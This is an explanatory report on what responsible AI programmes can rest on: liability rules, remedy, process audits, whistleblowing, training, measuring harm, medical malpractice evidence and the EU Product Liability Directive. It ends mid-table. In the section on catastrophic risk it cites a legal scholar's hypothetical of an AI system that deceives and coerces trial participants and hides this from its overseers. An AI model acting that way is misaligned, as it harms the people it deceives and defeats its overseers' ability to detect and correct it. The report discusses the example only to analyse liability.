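# What responsible AI practice can rest on: liability, remedy, process audits and organisational safeguards

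## What can a responsible AI programme be built on?

Responsible AI refers to the practices organisations use to try to keep their artificial intelligence systems from harming people. The systems range from chatbots to software that screens job applicants, prices loans or ranks hospital patients by urgency, and the harms range from a wrongful refusal to a death. Many companies now run a responsible AI programme, meaning the policies, staff and procedures they devote to this work. Programmes usually start from a list of principles such as fairness, safety and transparency. But an organisation can break a published principle with little consequence, so a programme also needs a foundation, meaning something that makes people act on the principles, such as the prospect of a lawsuit, an auditor with access to the code, or an engineer who can raise an alarm without losing her job.

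Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made an early inventory of proposed foundations. They collected 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and charities, nearly all issued after 2016, and sorted the contents by theme. Sixty contained some appeal to responsibility, a theme in which the reviewers included accountability, liability and acting with integrity. Only transparency (73) and fairness (68) were more common, and avoiding harm tied with responsibility at 60.

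The documents agreed less than it appears. They rarely defined responsibility, and they based it on quite different things. Four called for clarity about who bears responsibility and legal liability; the Internet Society wanted this settled in advance, and the Institute of Business Ethics wanted it written into contracts. A group of computer scientists emphasised remedy for the people harmed. The Indian government's policy institute and the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles from the city's university, focused instead on the reasons and processes that lead to harm. Three documents emphasised whistleblowing, two diversity, and one, a report to the French prime minister, ethics in scientific and technical education. The documents also differed on who was responsible (developers, designers, "institutions", "industry"), and even on whether to hold an AI system itself accountable,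 much as one would a person.

These small numbers can't be used to rank the proposals, because the same proposals also appear under other headings of the review. Nine documents supported a right to appeal or redress as a route to fairness, and ten suggested audits as a route to transparency. The numbers also aren't evidence that any of the proposals work, because Jobin and colleagues studied what organisations published. The review covered documents in five European languages, published up to April 2019, and 34 of the 84 came from the United States and Britain. The list is best read as hypotheses that people in the field found plausible before most of the proposals had been tried on AI.

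Principles of this kind have since lost ground to law and technical standards. The European Union's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019, and the EU's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and approved in March 2024 (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025, *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*). The Act binds companies, whereas the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST is voluntary. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) treats this difference as decisive for large-scale risks. Business leaders report a similar shift. In the survey behind Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covered many regions but not China, the share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was named as an influence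 on their practice by 36% of respondents, and the NIST framework by 33%. The share naming the OECD's AI Principles, an intergovernmental text of 2019, fell from 21% to 16%.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that statements of AI principles have improved the design of AI systems, though the main source it cites for this is from 2019. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) had already given a reason to doubt the effect of principles, which is that they are not binding and outsiders usually cannot check whether a developer follows them.

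### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsible AI and accountability still lack settled definitions. Gadekallu and colleagues define responsible AI as using AI responsibly in a way that helps society develop constructively, which is circular. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) merged responsibility into accountability because the definitions overlapped so much. Stanford HAI gives a better definition of responsible AI: the practices and governance mechanisms meant to ensure that AI systems are safe, fair and beneficial and perform as intended. But it puts accountability and liability in one entry, which covers everything from who owns a system inside the company to who pays compensation.

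Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the software underrates heart attacks in older women. Someone at the vendor had the job of testing it on older women. That person had a responsibility, which is a duty attached to a role and exists whether or not anything goes wrong. Accountability means that the manager who approved the release may have to explain the decision to a board or a regulator with the power to impose consequences. Liability is the narrower, legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, or to put it right, and enforcing it normally takes a settlement or a court. Harm here means a setback to a person's life, health, money, rights or opportunities that an AI system helped to cause.

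Knowing who built and ran an AI system may not be enough to ensure that someone answers for its failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what followed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures. It did not find that responses reliably followed when the developer and operator were known. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and operator drew few formal responses or none. Incidents with no known culprit, mostly faked images and recordings, seemed to provoke the strongest demands for a response and for new law. The finding is tentative because the database over-represents whatever journalists find interesting and only 48 of the incidents had a tagged response, but it is a reason for a programme to do more than name someone responsible for each system.

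Richards and colleagues also insist that responsibility covers the response to harm as well as its prevention, and the proposed foundations can be divided the same way. Training, team composition and most audits act before harm. Remedy comes afterwards and addresses the person harmed, through compensation, a reversed decision or an apology. Correction also comes afterwards, but it removes the cause of the harm from the system or the organisation. In the hospital example, the vendor could compensate one patient's family without fixing the software, or quietly fix the software without paying anyone. Remediation requires both remedy and correction. Liability acts both before and after harm, since a company pays afterwards, but expecting to pay may lead it to take more care beforehand, an effect lawyers and economists call deterrence.

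### How each foundation is supposed to reduce harm

Each of these arrangements affects harm only through a chain of events, any of which can fail to happen. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends documenting this chain for every kind of harm by stating what causes the harm, where someone could intervene, how the effect varies with circumstances, and what evidence would decide between competing explanations of the cause. Otherwise regulators may target something visible that accompanies the harm but doesn't cause it.

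The weakest link in a chain limits how much improving the other links can help. Suppose a chain has four links, three of which hold with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.2, in each case given that the earlier links held. The whole chain works about 15% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Perfecting one of the strong links raises that to 16%, while doubling the weak link's probability raises it to 29%. An organisation that spends money on the part it already does well may therefore gain almost nothing.

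Liability is meant to change incentives. A person suffers harm, learns that an AI system played a part, proves it and wins compensation or a settlement. The company and others watching then come to expect such bills. If a precaution costs less than the expected bill, they take it, and fewer people get hurt. For AI, the early steps in this process look the most likely to fail. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but a job applicant may never find out that software rejected her application, let alone why. If people never bring claims, the company has no bills to expect, so liability gives it no reason to take precautions.

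Remedy is worth providing simply because it helps the person who receives it. It can reduce future harm only if the complaint reaches people who can diagnose the fault, they find the cause behind the single case, and someone changes the system for everyone. This process is likely to fail between payment and diagnosis, because the department that pays claimants and closes their files is seldom the one that retrains models.

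A process audit is a structured check of how a system was designed, built, tested and approved, and is meant to reveal faults. The auditor needs access to records and staff, and the skill to recognise a problem. Someone with the power to act must then learn of the finding and make a change that removes the fault. Auditors can be denied access, particularly if they are outsiders, but it is probably more worrying when the faults they find go unfixed. If nobody has to respond to the audit report, the company can commission the audit, publish it and go on as before. That would be symbolic compliance, which means adopting a safeguard's visible form without the conduct it is meant to produce.

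Whistleblowing also reveals faults, and it draws on firsthand knowledge that auditors lack. For it to prevent or limit harm, a worker must notice a danger, judge it serious, and report it to a manager, a regulator or the public. The recipient must then believe the report, have authority over the system, and step in before the damage is done or at least before it grows. Fear of retaliation, such as dismissal or a stalled career, can deter workers from reporting, and most legal protection addresses this problem. It does not ensure that the recipient will believe the report or have the authority to stop a release.

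Ethics training and diverse teams are supposed to supply knowledge. For training to work, a developer must learn to recognise a kind of problem, remember the lesson months later, spot the problem in her own work, and have the time and authority to act on it. The last step seems the most likely to fail. Surveys of AI developers cited in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* suggest that most already understand at least some of the ethical implications of what they build, but feel pressure to put performance and innovation first. If so, lack of knowledge is not their main problem. But 59% of organisations told Stanford HAI that gaps in knowledge and training were a main obstacle to responsible AI, while 48% named budgets. Both findings could be true, because the managers who responded may have been thinking of technical skills or knowledge of new regulations.

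The argument for diverse teams is that a person with a different background or profession will notice what others overlook. For this to improve the product, that person has to speak up, colleagues have to take the point seriously, and the design has to change. A diverse team can still miss problems, because nobody knows about every group a product will affect, and a team can look varied while its members share the same schooling and assumptions. Problems that someone does notice may go unaddressed if junior members keep quiet or senior ones do not listen.

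The chains for audit, whistleblowing, training and diversity all lead to the same point, where someone knows about a fault. Someone, often another person, must then decide whether to spend money or delay a product to fix it, and knowing about the fault does not ensure that they will. Liability directly affects the decision to fix it, but only if faults and their victims come to light. So the foundations may need one another more than their advocates tend to suggest, and a weak result for one on its own would not prove it useless in combination with the others.

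### What would show that harm fell

Organisations report a great deal about their programmes, mostly about the early links. Evidence about a programme can be separated into four levels. Activity is what the organisation did, and output is what that activity directly produced. A changed system is a difference in the product or in how people use it. Changed harm is a difference in what happens to the people affected. The entries below are invented but typical of each level.

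| Level | Ethics training | Process audit | Reporting channel for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 500 engineers attended | Auditors examined ten systems | The company opened a confidential line |
| Output | 450 passed the test at the end | Auditors published ten reports | Workers sent in 30 warnings |
| Changed system | Engineers removed a data field that stood in for ethnicity | Developers retrained a model that failed on older patients | Managers delayed a release and repaired the fault |
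| Changed harm | Fewer people wrongly refused a loan | Fewer missed heart attacks | Fewer injured users |

Evidence at one level does not establish the next. Evidence of a changed system comes closest, but even a real improvement in the software may not reduce harm if, for instance, staff ignore its output. Evidence about AI quickly becomes scarce towards the bottom of the table. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) concludes that it remains unclear whether accountability mechanisms function at all once a system has caused harm. Nearer the top, where there is more evidence, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews half a decade of research. It finds that companies have adopted toolkits and guidelines more widely, which is evidence of activity, but that practitioners still contend with limited training and uneven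 organisational support.

Asking companies whether their responsible AI policies work is no substitute for measuring the effects. In 2025, 25% of the organisations answering Stanford HAI's question about the effects of these policies said that they had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Yet the share of organisations reporting any incident stayed at 8%, and among those the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Both sets of answers could be true, since incidents might have risen even more without the policies. But the organisations reporting a reduction were giving an opinion about what would otherwise have happened, which nobody measured.

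Counting incidents, the obvious alternative, can mislead badly. Suppose an organisation's systems cause 100 harms in a year and it records 20% of them, so its register shows 20. The next year it opens a new reporting channel, which reveals faults early enough to reduce the true number of harms to 80 and raises the recorded share to 50%. The register now shows 40. Real harm has fallen by a fifth while recorded harm has doubled, and a manager who judges the channel by the register will close it. Conversely, if harms rise from 100 to 150 while frightened staff record only 10% of them, the register falls from 20 to 15 and the organisation appears to have improved.

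Something close to this has happened in American hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked samples of older and disabled patients on the public Medicare programme for harm directly, instead of relying on hospitals' reports. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 27% of those patients were harmed in hospital in October 2008, and about a quarter ten years later. The share of harm that hospitals captured changed far more, from an estimated 14% in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) to around half in its *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). On those figures, a tally of captured harm would have roughly tripled while patients were, if anything, slightly safer. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure covers only incident reporting systems, whereas the later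 one counts a harm as missed only if it was absent from every monitoring system a hospital had, according to the trade site TechTarget. Part of the increase therefore comes from counting more systems.

The hospital studies also show that harms can be recorded without being investigated. Of 48 captured harms for which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17 for possible causes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Patients benefit from better recording when someone acts on the record.

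For AI there is a further complication, which is that use is growing so fast. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities:

*recorded harms = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded*

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in use from harm per use for conversations in which Americans turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They took figures OpenAI had published about its own users, extended them by assumption to other companies' chatbots, and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from roughly 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, while the rate per conversation fell from 60%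 to 33%. Harm here means a bad response from the chatbot, not necessarily an injury. The estimate is uncertain: when they allowed for the uncertainty in their inputs, they gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling, and about 10% that both were rising, with the rest undecided.

The rate per conversation is the better guide to whether the companies' safeguards improved, but the total shows how much harm the public bears, and it can rise even as the rate falls. A programme that reports only the more flattering number leaves one of these questions unanswered.

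Public data cannot yet supply these quantities for most harms. For the chatbot question, the AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, against estimates in the millions. The database recorded 362 AI incidents of all kinds in 2025, up from 233 the year before, whereas the OECD's automated news monitor registered 435 in January 2026 alone, according to Stanford HAI. The totals differ because human editors vet the database's entries, while the monitor uses software to gather news in many languages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes a different problem with companies' own disclosures, which is that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' willingness to sue as well as on injury. Mandatory reporting might eventually help, but as of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found such duties only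 in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches or loss of control. None of the three regimes requires authorities to publish the reports.

A convincing test of a foundation would therefore need a way of measuring harm that the foundation itself does not change, such as an independent check of a random sample of decisions, done the same way before and after. It would need to measure harm relative to the amount of use. It would also need a comparison group, ideally teams or products randomly assigned to receive the safeguard later, because AI systems change so quickly that almost any before-and-after difference could have another cause. A large company with many teams could do all this.

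### When evidence from another industry carries over

Direct evidence about AI is scarce, so much of the available evidence comes from other settings, such as doctors facing malpractice suits, factories under pollution inspection, banks and building sites. This evidence is worth using, but with care. Four questions help to decide how far a result applies to AI.

1. Did the researchers measure harm, or only something earlier in the chain? A study showing that inspected factories filed more paperwork is evidence about paperwork in any industry.
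2. Which links produced the effect, and does AI have them? The name of the safeguard matters less than the working parts behind it.
3. Can people see the harm, and trace it to a cause, about as easily? Liability and complaints depend heavily on this.
4. Do the people who must act face similar pressures? A precaution that costs a hospital an hour may cost a software company a lead over its rivals.

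Commercial flying became much safer over several decades, and many people credit a large part of that to the industry's shared accident records. The AI Incident Database copied the idea of shared records, but without the investigators who make aviation's records useful. In aviation, specialist teams investigate each accident and publish what they learn. The AI database mostly contains newspaper articles, which seldom have enough technical detail to help a developer avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues report that its editors invited developers and operators to add their own accounts, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had any response. Published investigations can provide the missing detail. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, a researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk from the public record because transport regulators had investigated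 and published their reports. Brundage and colleagues made the related point that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions behind them, not because manufacturers advertise their commitment to safety.

On the third question, AI can do either better or worse than the industry it borrows from. Trained staff are watching when a hospital patient is harmed, and hospitals still missed half of the harm. Nobody is watching when an algorithm wrongly turns someone down for a flat. But software, unlike a surgeon, can log every decision it makes, and one repair can reach every user overnight. An organisation that keeps such logs and lets independent people examine them may detect and correct harm more reliably than a hospital does, while one that keeps no logs will probably do worse.

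Evidence that a safeguard failed in another field often applies to AI better than evidence that it worked. If a safeguard reduces harm where the harm is visible, the cause is plain and a regulator has real power, that is only weak evidence that it will work for AI systems that lack all three conditions. If it fails even under those conditions, anyone who expects it to work for AI should explain which link between the safeguard and reduced harm is stronger for AI.

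## How is legal liability supposed to prevent harm, and has it done so in other fields?

Courts held people liable for accidents long before AI existed, so researchers have been able to compare the theory of liability with what happened in practice. The theory comes mainly from economics and starts from the fact that a company running a risky system keeps the profits while outsiders suffer many of the injuries. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains how the prospect of having to pay for harm should deter it under the two main legal rules, negligence and strict liability.

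### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the courts require. The best-known test of how much care that is comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in a 1947 case about a runaway barge compared the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Under the Hand formula, a company that leaves out a precaution is negligent if

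*B < P × L*

Taken literally this can demand too much, since few precautions remove a risk altogether. Shavell's version counts only the part of the risk that the precaution removes. If it lowers the probability of a loss *h* from *p* to *p′*, it is worth taking when its cost *x* satisfies

*x < (p − p′) × h*

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than courts require. In the basic theory, both rules produce the same precautions if courts set the standard correctly and every victim recovers in full. A strictly liable company refuses a precaution that costs more than it saves in damages. A company facing the negligence rule takes exactly the care that courts require, since it then owes nothing.

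Strict liability and negligence differ in how much risky activity they allow, as Shavell first showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a company has taken every worthwhile precaution, at a cost of $2 each time it runs a system. Each run earns $4 and still causes $3 of expected harm. Under negligence the company owes nothing for that remaining harm, so it gains $2 a run and runs the system as often as it can, even though each run leaves society $1 worse off. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so it would lose $1 a run and stop. Negligence therefore permits too much of any activity that stays dangerous even when people do it carefully.

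Courts also need to know less under strict liability. To find negligence, a court must work out which precautions were available, what they would have cost and which ones the company took. It cannot require care that it cannot observe, so under negligence a company has no legal reason to take such care. For AI, that might include searching hard for failures before release. A strictly liable company has a reason to search hard even if no court would find out, because it pays for the harm from failures whether or not it was careful.

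### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 2%. It prevents $3 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying, and a strictly liable company that expects to pay for all the harm will buy it. But the company may not buy it if some victims never claim or cannot prove their case, or if the company could not pay the full bill.

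| Situation under strict liability | Expected cost to the company without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Saving | Worth $2m to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim recovers in full | $5m | $2m | $3m | Yes |
| One victim in three recovers | $1.67m | $0.67m | $1m | No |
| The company can pay at most $30m | $1.5m | $0.6m | $0.9m | No |
| One victim in three recovers, and courts triple the damages | $5m | $2m | $3m | Yes |
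| The company can pay at most $30m but must insure for $100m, and the insurer checks for the safeguard | $5m | $2m | $3m | Yes |
| The same, but the insurer cannot check | $5m | $5m | $0 | No |

Tripling the damages applies a general rule. If companies pay for only a fraction *q* of the harm they cause, courts can restore the incentive to prevent it by multiplying damages by 1/*q*. Shavell supports extra damages for this purpose, but not for harm that is easy to notice and trace, because there they would push companies into wasteful precautions. The multiplier is also useless against a company with $30 million, which could not pay $100 million in damages even before they were tripled.

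Compulsory insurance helps with that second problem if the insurer can see what the company does. An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones charges them the same, which gives the company even less reason to buy the safeguard than it would have uninsured. Insurance also does not make up for missing claims, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. A small company whose victims rarely sue would therefore need both a multiplier and an insurer that inspects.

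Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability when a company has limited means. Under negligence, a company that buys the $2 million safeguard owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the safeguard saves it the whole expected bill, whereas under strict liability the safeguard only reduces that bill. A company with $50 million to lose faces an expected bill of $2.5 million without the safeguard, so it buys the safeguard under negligence. Under strict liability it would save only $1.5 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. A company with $30 million to lose skips the safeguard under either rule.

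Legal costs weaken liability further. Shavell cites estimates that running the system costs a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. Victims decide whether to sue by comparing their own costs and gains, and have no reason to count the future accidents that a lawsuit might prevent. In one of his examples, a person will certainly lose $100 unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution that cuts the chance of that loss to 1%. Suing costs $200, so nobody sues and the injurer doesn't take the precaution.

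### What happened when doctors faced less liability

Most of the evidence comes from American medicine, because states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Many capped the damages that patients can win for pain, suffering and other losses without a market price. If the threat of lawsuits makes doctors careful, care should get worse in states that introduce a cap, compared with states that don't.

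Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that liability did prevent harm in medicine. They used hospital records from 31 states, five of which introduced caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and 22 measures of avoidable harm to patients. Preventable injuries rose by 16% after the caps while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%, according to Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, which argues for raising California's cap. Deaths did not detectably rise. Engstrom (2015), in the online journal *Jotwell*, reviewed an earlier draft of the study and noted weaknesses, including that hospital billing records miss many injuries and that some other change in the five states could be responsible. The rise in injuries was also gradual, so studies that looked only at the first years after a cap may have missed it.

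Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied a similar question using hospital data from 1979 to 2005 and found almost no change after a cap. Deaths among hospital patients with conditions such as heart attacks and strokes rose by 0.8%, and the margin of error ruled out a rise of more than 6.6%. Avoidable hospital admissions rose by 0.3%, with an upper limit of 4.9%. Preventable complications of childbirth fell slightly. These results don't necessarily contradict Zabinski and Black's. Frakes and Jena left out injuries during surgery because a change in liability may change which patients surgeons agree to operate on. Zabinski and Black may have caught mistakes that Frakes and Jena did not look for, but a different mix of patients could also explain part of the increase Zabinski and Black found.

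The wider literature mostly suggests that malpractice liability has little or no effect on the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a JAMA review of 37 studies, found no association between liability risk and quality in most of them. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link and five found limited evidence. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. The 16 studies of childbirth were more evenly divided, with nine finding no significant association and seven finding limited evidence of one.

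Critics think this review makes deterrence look weaker than it is. In an accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, Sage and Underhill (2020) warned that the review mixed subtle legal changes, which doctors may not know about, with other measures such as claims and premiums, and that this could hide a real effect. Needleman adds that many of the studies were too small to detect an effect, and that nearly all the estimates from legal reforms were consistent with worse care under weaker liability. This is a fair objection to treating every statistically insignificant result as evidence of no effect, but it has less force against Frakes and Jena, whose estimates were fairly precise and did not lean consistently in either direction.

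The newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), also concluded that caps do not generally make patients' outcomes worse, although they reduce the use of many medical services. The review considered more than 100 pieces of evidence and received funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association. It also describes research on active-duty soldiers treated at American military bases, an unusually strong test because these patients cannot sue for malpractice at all. Doctors there ordered fewer diagnostic procedures and spent less on inpatient care, but a study of births found no evidence that immunity from lawsuits affected the health outcomes measured.

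Liability can change what doctors do without clearly making patients safer. *Regulating malpractice risk and medical decision‐making* (2025) compares North Carolina with Florida and finds that caps on damages reduced caesarean births by about 5%. Other studies of births disagree. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that legal reforms reduced intensive procedures, ten that reforms increased them and 30 of no detectable effect. The worry about defensive medicine, which is care that protects the doctor more than the patient, still applies to AI, because a company afraid of lawsuits might write longer disclaimers and keep the same model.

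Malpractice law may deter so weakly because careless doctors pay for very little of the harm they cause. Engstrom reports that only around 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims wins nothing. If the company in the worked example faced those odds, its $2 million safeguard would save it about $50,000, and courts would have to multiply damages by 60 to restore the incentive. Most doctors also carry insurance, and their premiums rarely depend on their own record. The medical evidence is therefore a poor test of what liability would do if injurers paid for most of the harm they caused, though it is a better guide to the common case in which they don't.

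Frakes and Jena found a large effect when states changed what the law expected of doctors. Malpractice law mostly judges doctors by the customs of their own profession, so it rarely requires better care than they already give. Some states had judged doctors by local custom and later switched to a national standard. In states where care had been worse than average, the switch required better care, and care improved. Deaths among selected hospital patients fell by 8% to 9% and preventable complications of childbirth by 40% to 42%, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. Where care had been better than average, it did not clearly decline. States with a poor record might have improved anyway, but Frakes and Jena saw no sign that the improvement began before the law changed. They suspect that doctors may have learned from the new standard what good care was, which is a different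 explanation from fear of lawsuits. Either way, a clear legal standard may do more to improve care than larger awards.

### Cars and aircraft

Evidence from outside medicine is also mixed. No-fault car insurance compensates injured people regardless of fault, which lowers the financial cost of careless driving. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked increase in deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted it, while others found no effect in American states.

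*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studies a 1994 US law that freed manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners who could no longer count on suing the manufacturer took more care. This fits the theory that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves unless courts also penalise their carelessness. Because the planes had already been built, the result is little evidence of whether liability leads to better designs. It is most relevant to AI products whose users control much of the risk, and hardly applies to a job applicant rejected by software she did not choose.

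The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* reviews the evidence and case studies and concludes that product liability does not produce the efficient level of safety that theory predicts. It also warns that courts may discourage new products that would be safer overall if they treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones. For example, they might discourage a self-driving car that prevents ten ordinary crashes but causes an unusual one.

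### Does the theory hold for AI?

Proving causation is likely to be harder for AI than for surgery. Courts traditionally make a defendant pay only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a hiring tool raises the number of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 100 to 140. The chance that the tool caused any one of those rejections is 40 in 140, or about 29%, so no applicant can win and the company pays nothing for the 40 extra rejections. Shavell describes an alternative called proportional liability, under which the company would pay each of the 140 people 29% of their loss, making the total equal to the harm it caused. A court could do this only if it could estimate how many rejections the tool caused, which is a good reason to require companies to keep records of their systems' decisions.

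When a system harms many people slightly, each has too little at stake to hire a lawyer, as with the $100 loss above. Others, like the rejected job applicant, may never learn that software was involved, so the share who sue is probably even lower than in medicine. Liability has a better chance of preventing deaths and other obvious injuries.

Several companies usually share responsibility for an AI system. If a developer and the business using its model split all damages equally under strict liability, the developer's $2 million safeguard saves it only $1.5 million, so the developer won't buy it unless the other company contributes. Negligence works better here because if only the developer was careless, it would owe the full $100 million. Some evidence from medicine suggests that the way damages are divided matters. Many states have limited the rule that lets a victim collect all the damages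 from any one of several defendants. For childbirth, Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings that these limits improved outcomes, three of no effect and none of harm. A plausible reason is that careless doctors could no longer leave a richer co-defendant to pay. The same reform has a drawback for AI, because a victim of a tiny app company may recover nothing unless the larger developer behind it has to pay.

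AI companies may respond to liability more than doctors do, because they have lawyers who follow the law closely and their own money is often at stake. But the negligence rule gives them little guidance while the field has few settled safety practices, and the malpractice evidence suggests that guidance matters. Strict liability avoids this problem, but courts mainly reserve it for especially dangerous activities such as blasting. American courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell (2018) rejects this condition in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If courts keep the condition, the spread of AI could become an argument against applying strict liability to it.

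### Paying for catastrophes before they happen

Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as a system that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, would bankrupt any developer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind, where compensation would be impossible. He proposes charging developers for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, whenever an AI system caused an ordinary harm that could easily have been a disaster.

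In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that loss would give each a further $20 million in damages. Weil would combine these extra damages with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not release the model.

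The $2 billion is the right amount only if a release this risky reliably leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit first. If only one in ten such releases did, the multiplier rule would require $20 billion, and the developer might again be unable to pay. Insurance could cover the gap, but Shavell noted in 2005 that some American jurisdictions did not allow insurance against punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that they resist awards that are a high multiple of the victim's loss, which in his example is a multiple of 200.

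Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. By his account, they doubt that liability can deal with very large harms, and worry that strict liability would slow innovation, that court rulings would come too late and that some developers would ignore the legal risk. Weil replies that legislators could settle the rules in advance, and that an insurer would be more cautious than a reckless developer. He also argues that regulators must estimate the same catastrophic risks as juries, but earlier and with less information. That is true of some regulation, but a regulator can require a safety test without estimating the harm in dollars, as a jury must do to set these damages.

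They also disagree about whether AI law should copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of American nuclear power companies, required them to carry insurance up to that limit and left the public to bear any larger loss. Weil thinks this approach makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because it removes the developer's reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

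Another objection is that companies might learn to prevent the small, revealing accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil accepts this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would make the damages depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk, so that developers would gain most from precautions that reduce both. Juries would then have to estimate that connection as well. And if a dangerous system gives no warning before it fails, there is no earlier case in which a court could award damages. Weil concedes this, and also that liability cannot cover some harms. For example, if one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and a third company responds by rushing out an unsafe system, a court is unlikely to hold the first company liable.

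## Who can be held liable for AI harm today, and have companies changed their products?

From 9 December 2026, EU law treats software as a product, so a company that sells a defective AI system can owe compensation even if it took care. American judges are applying ordinary product liability, negligence and consumer law case by case to chatbots.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, which the 1985 law it replaces left unclear. The recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet without installing it, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.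 Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product, and the directive does not apply to free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This liability is narrower than strict liability in economic theory, which does not require a defect. A vendor may therefore owe nothing if its triage software misses a heart attack that nobody could expect any system to catch.

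A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A company cannot use this defence merely because it did not look for the defect. Manufacturers of ordinary goods can also argue that a defect arose after the sale, but a software company cannot if it still controls the software and the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

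Several companies can be liable for the same injury. If the triage vendor built its software on another company's defective model, a patient could sue both, and either might have to pay the full amount. This partly solves the problem of the tiny app company that cannot pay. A business also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and then sells it, or if it puts its own brand on a product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is also liable. None of them can use a contract to exclude liability to the injured person.

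The main gap is in the losses that count.

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Triage software misses a patient's heart attack | Yes, as personal injury |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychiatric illness | Yes, if the chatbot was defective |
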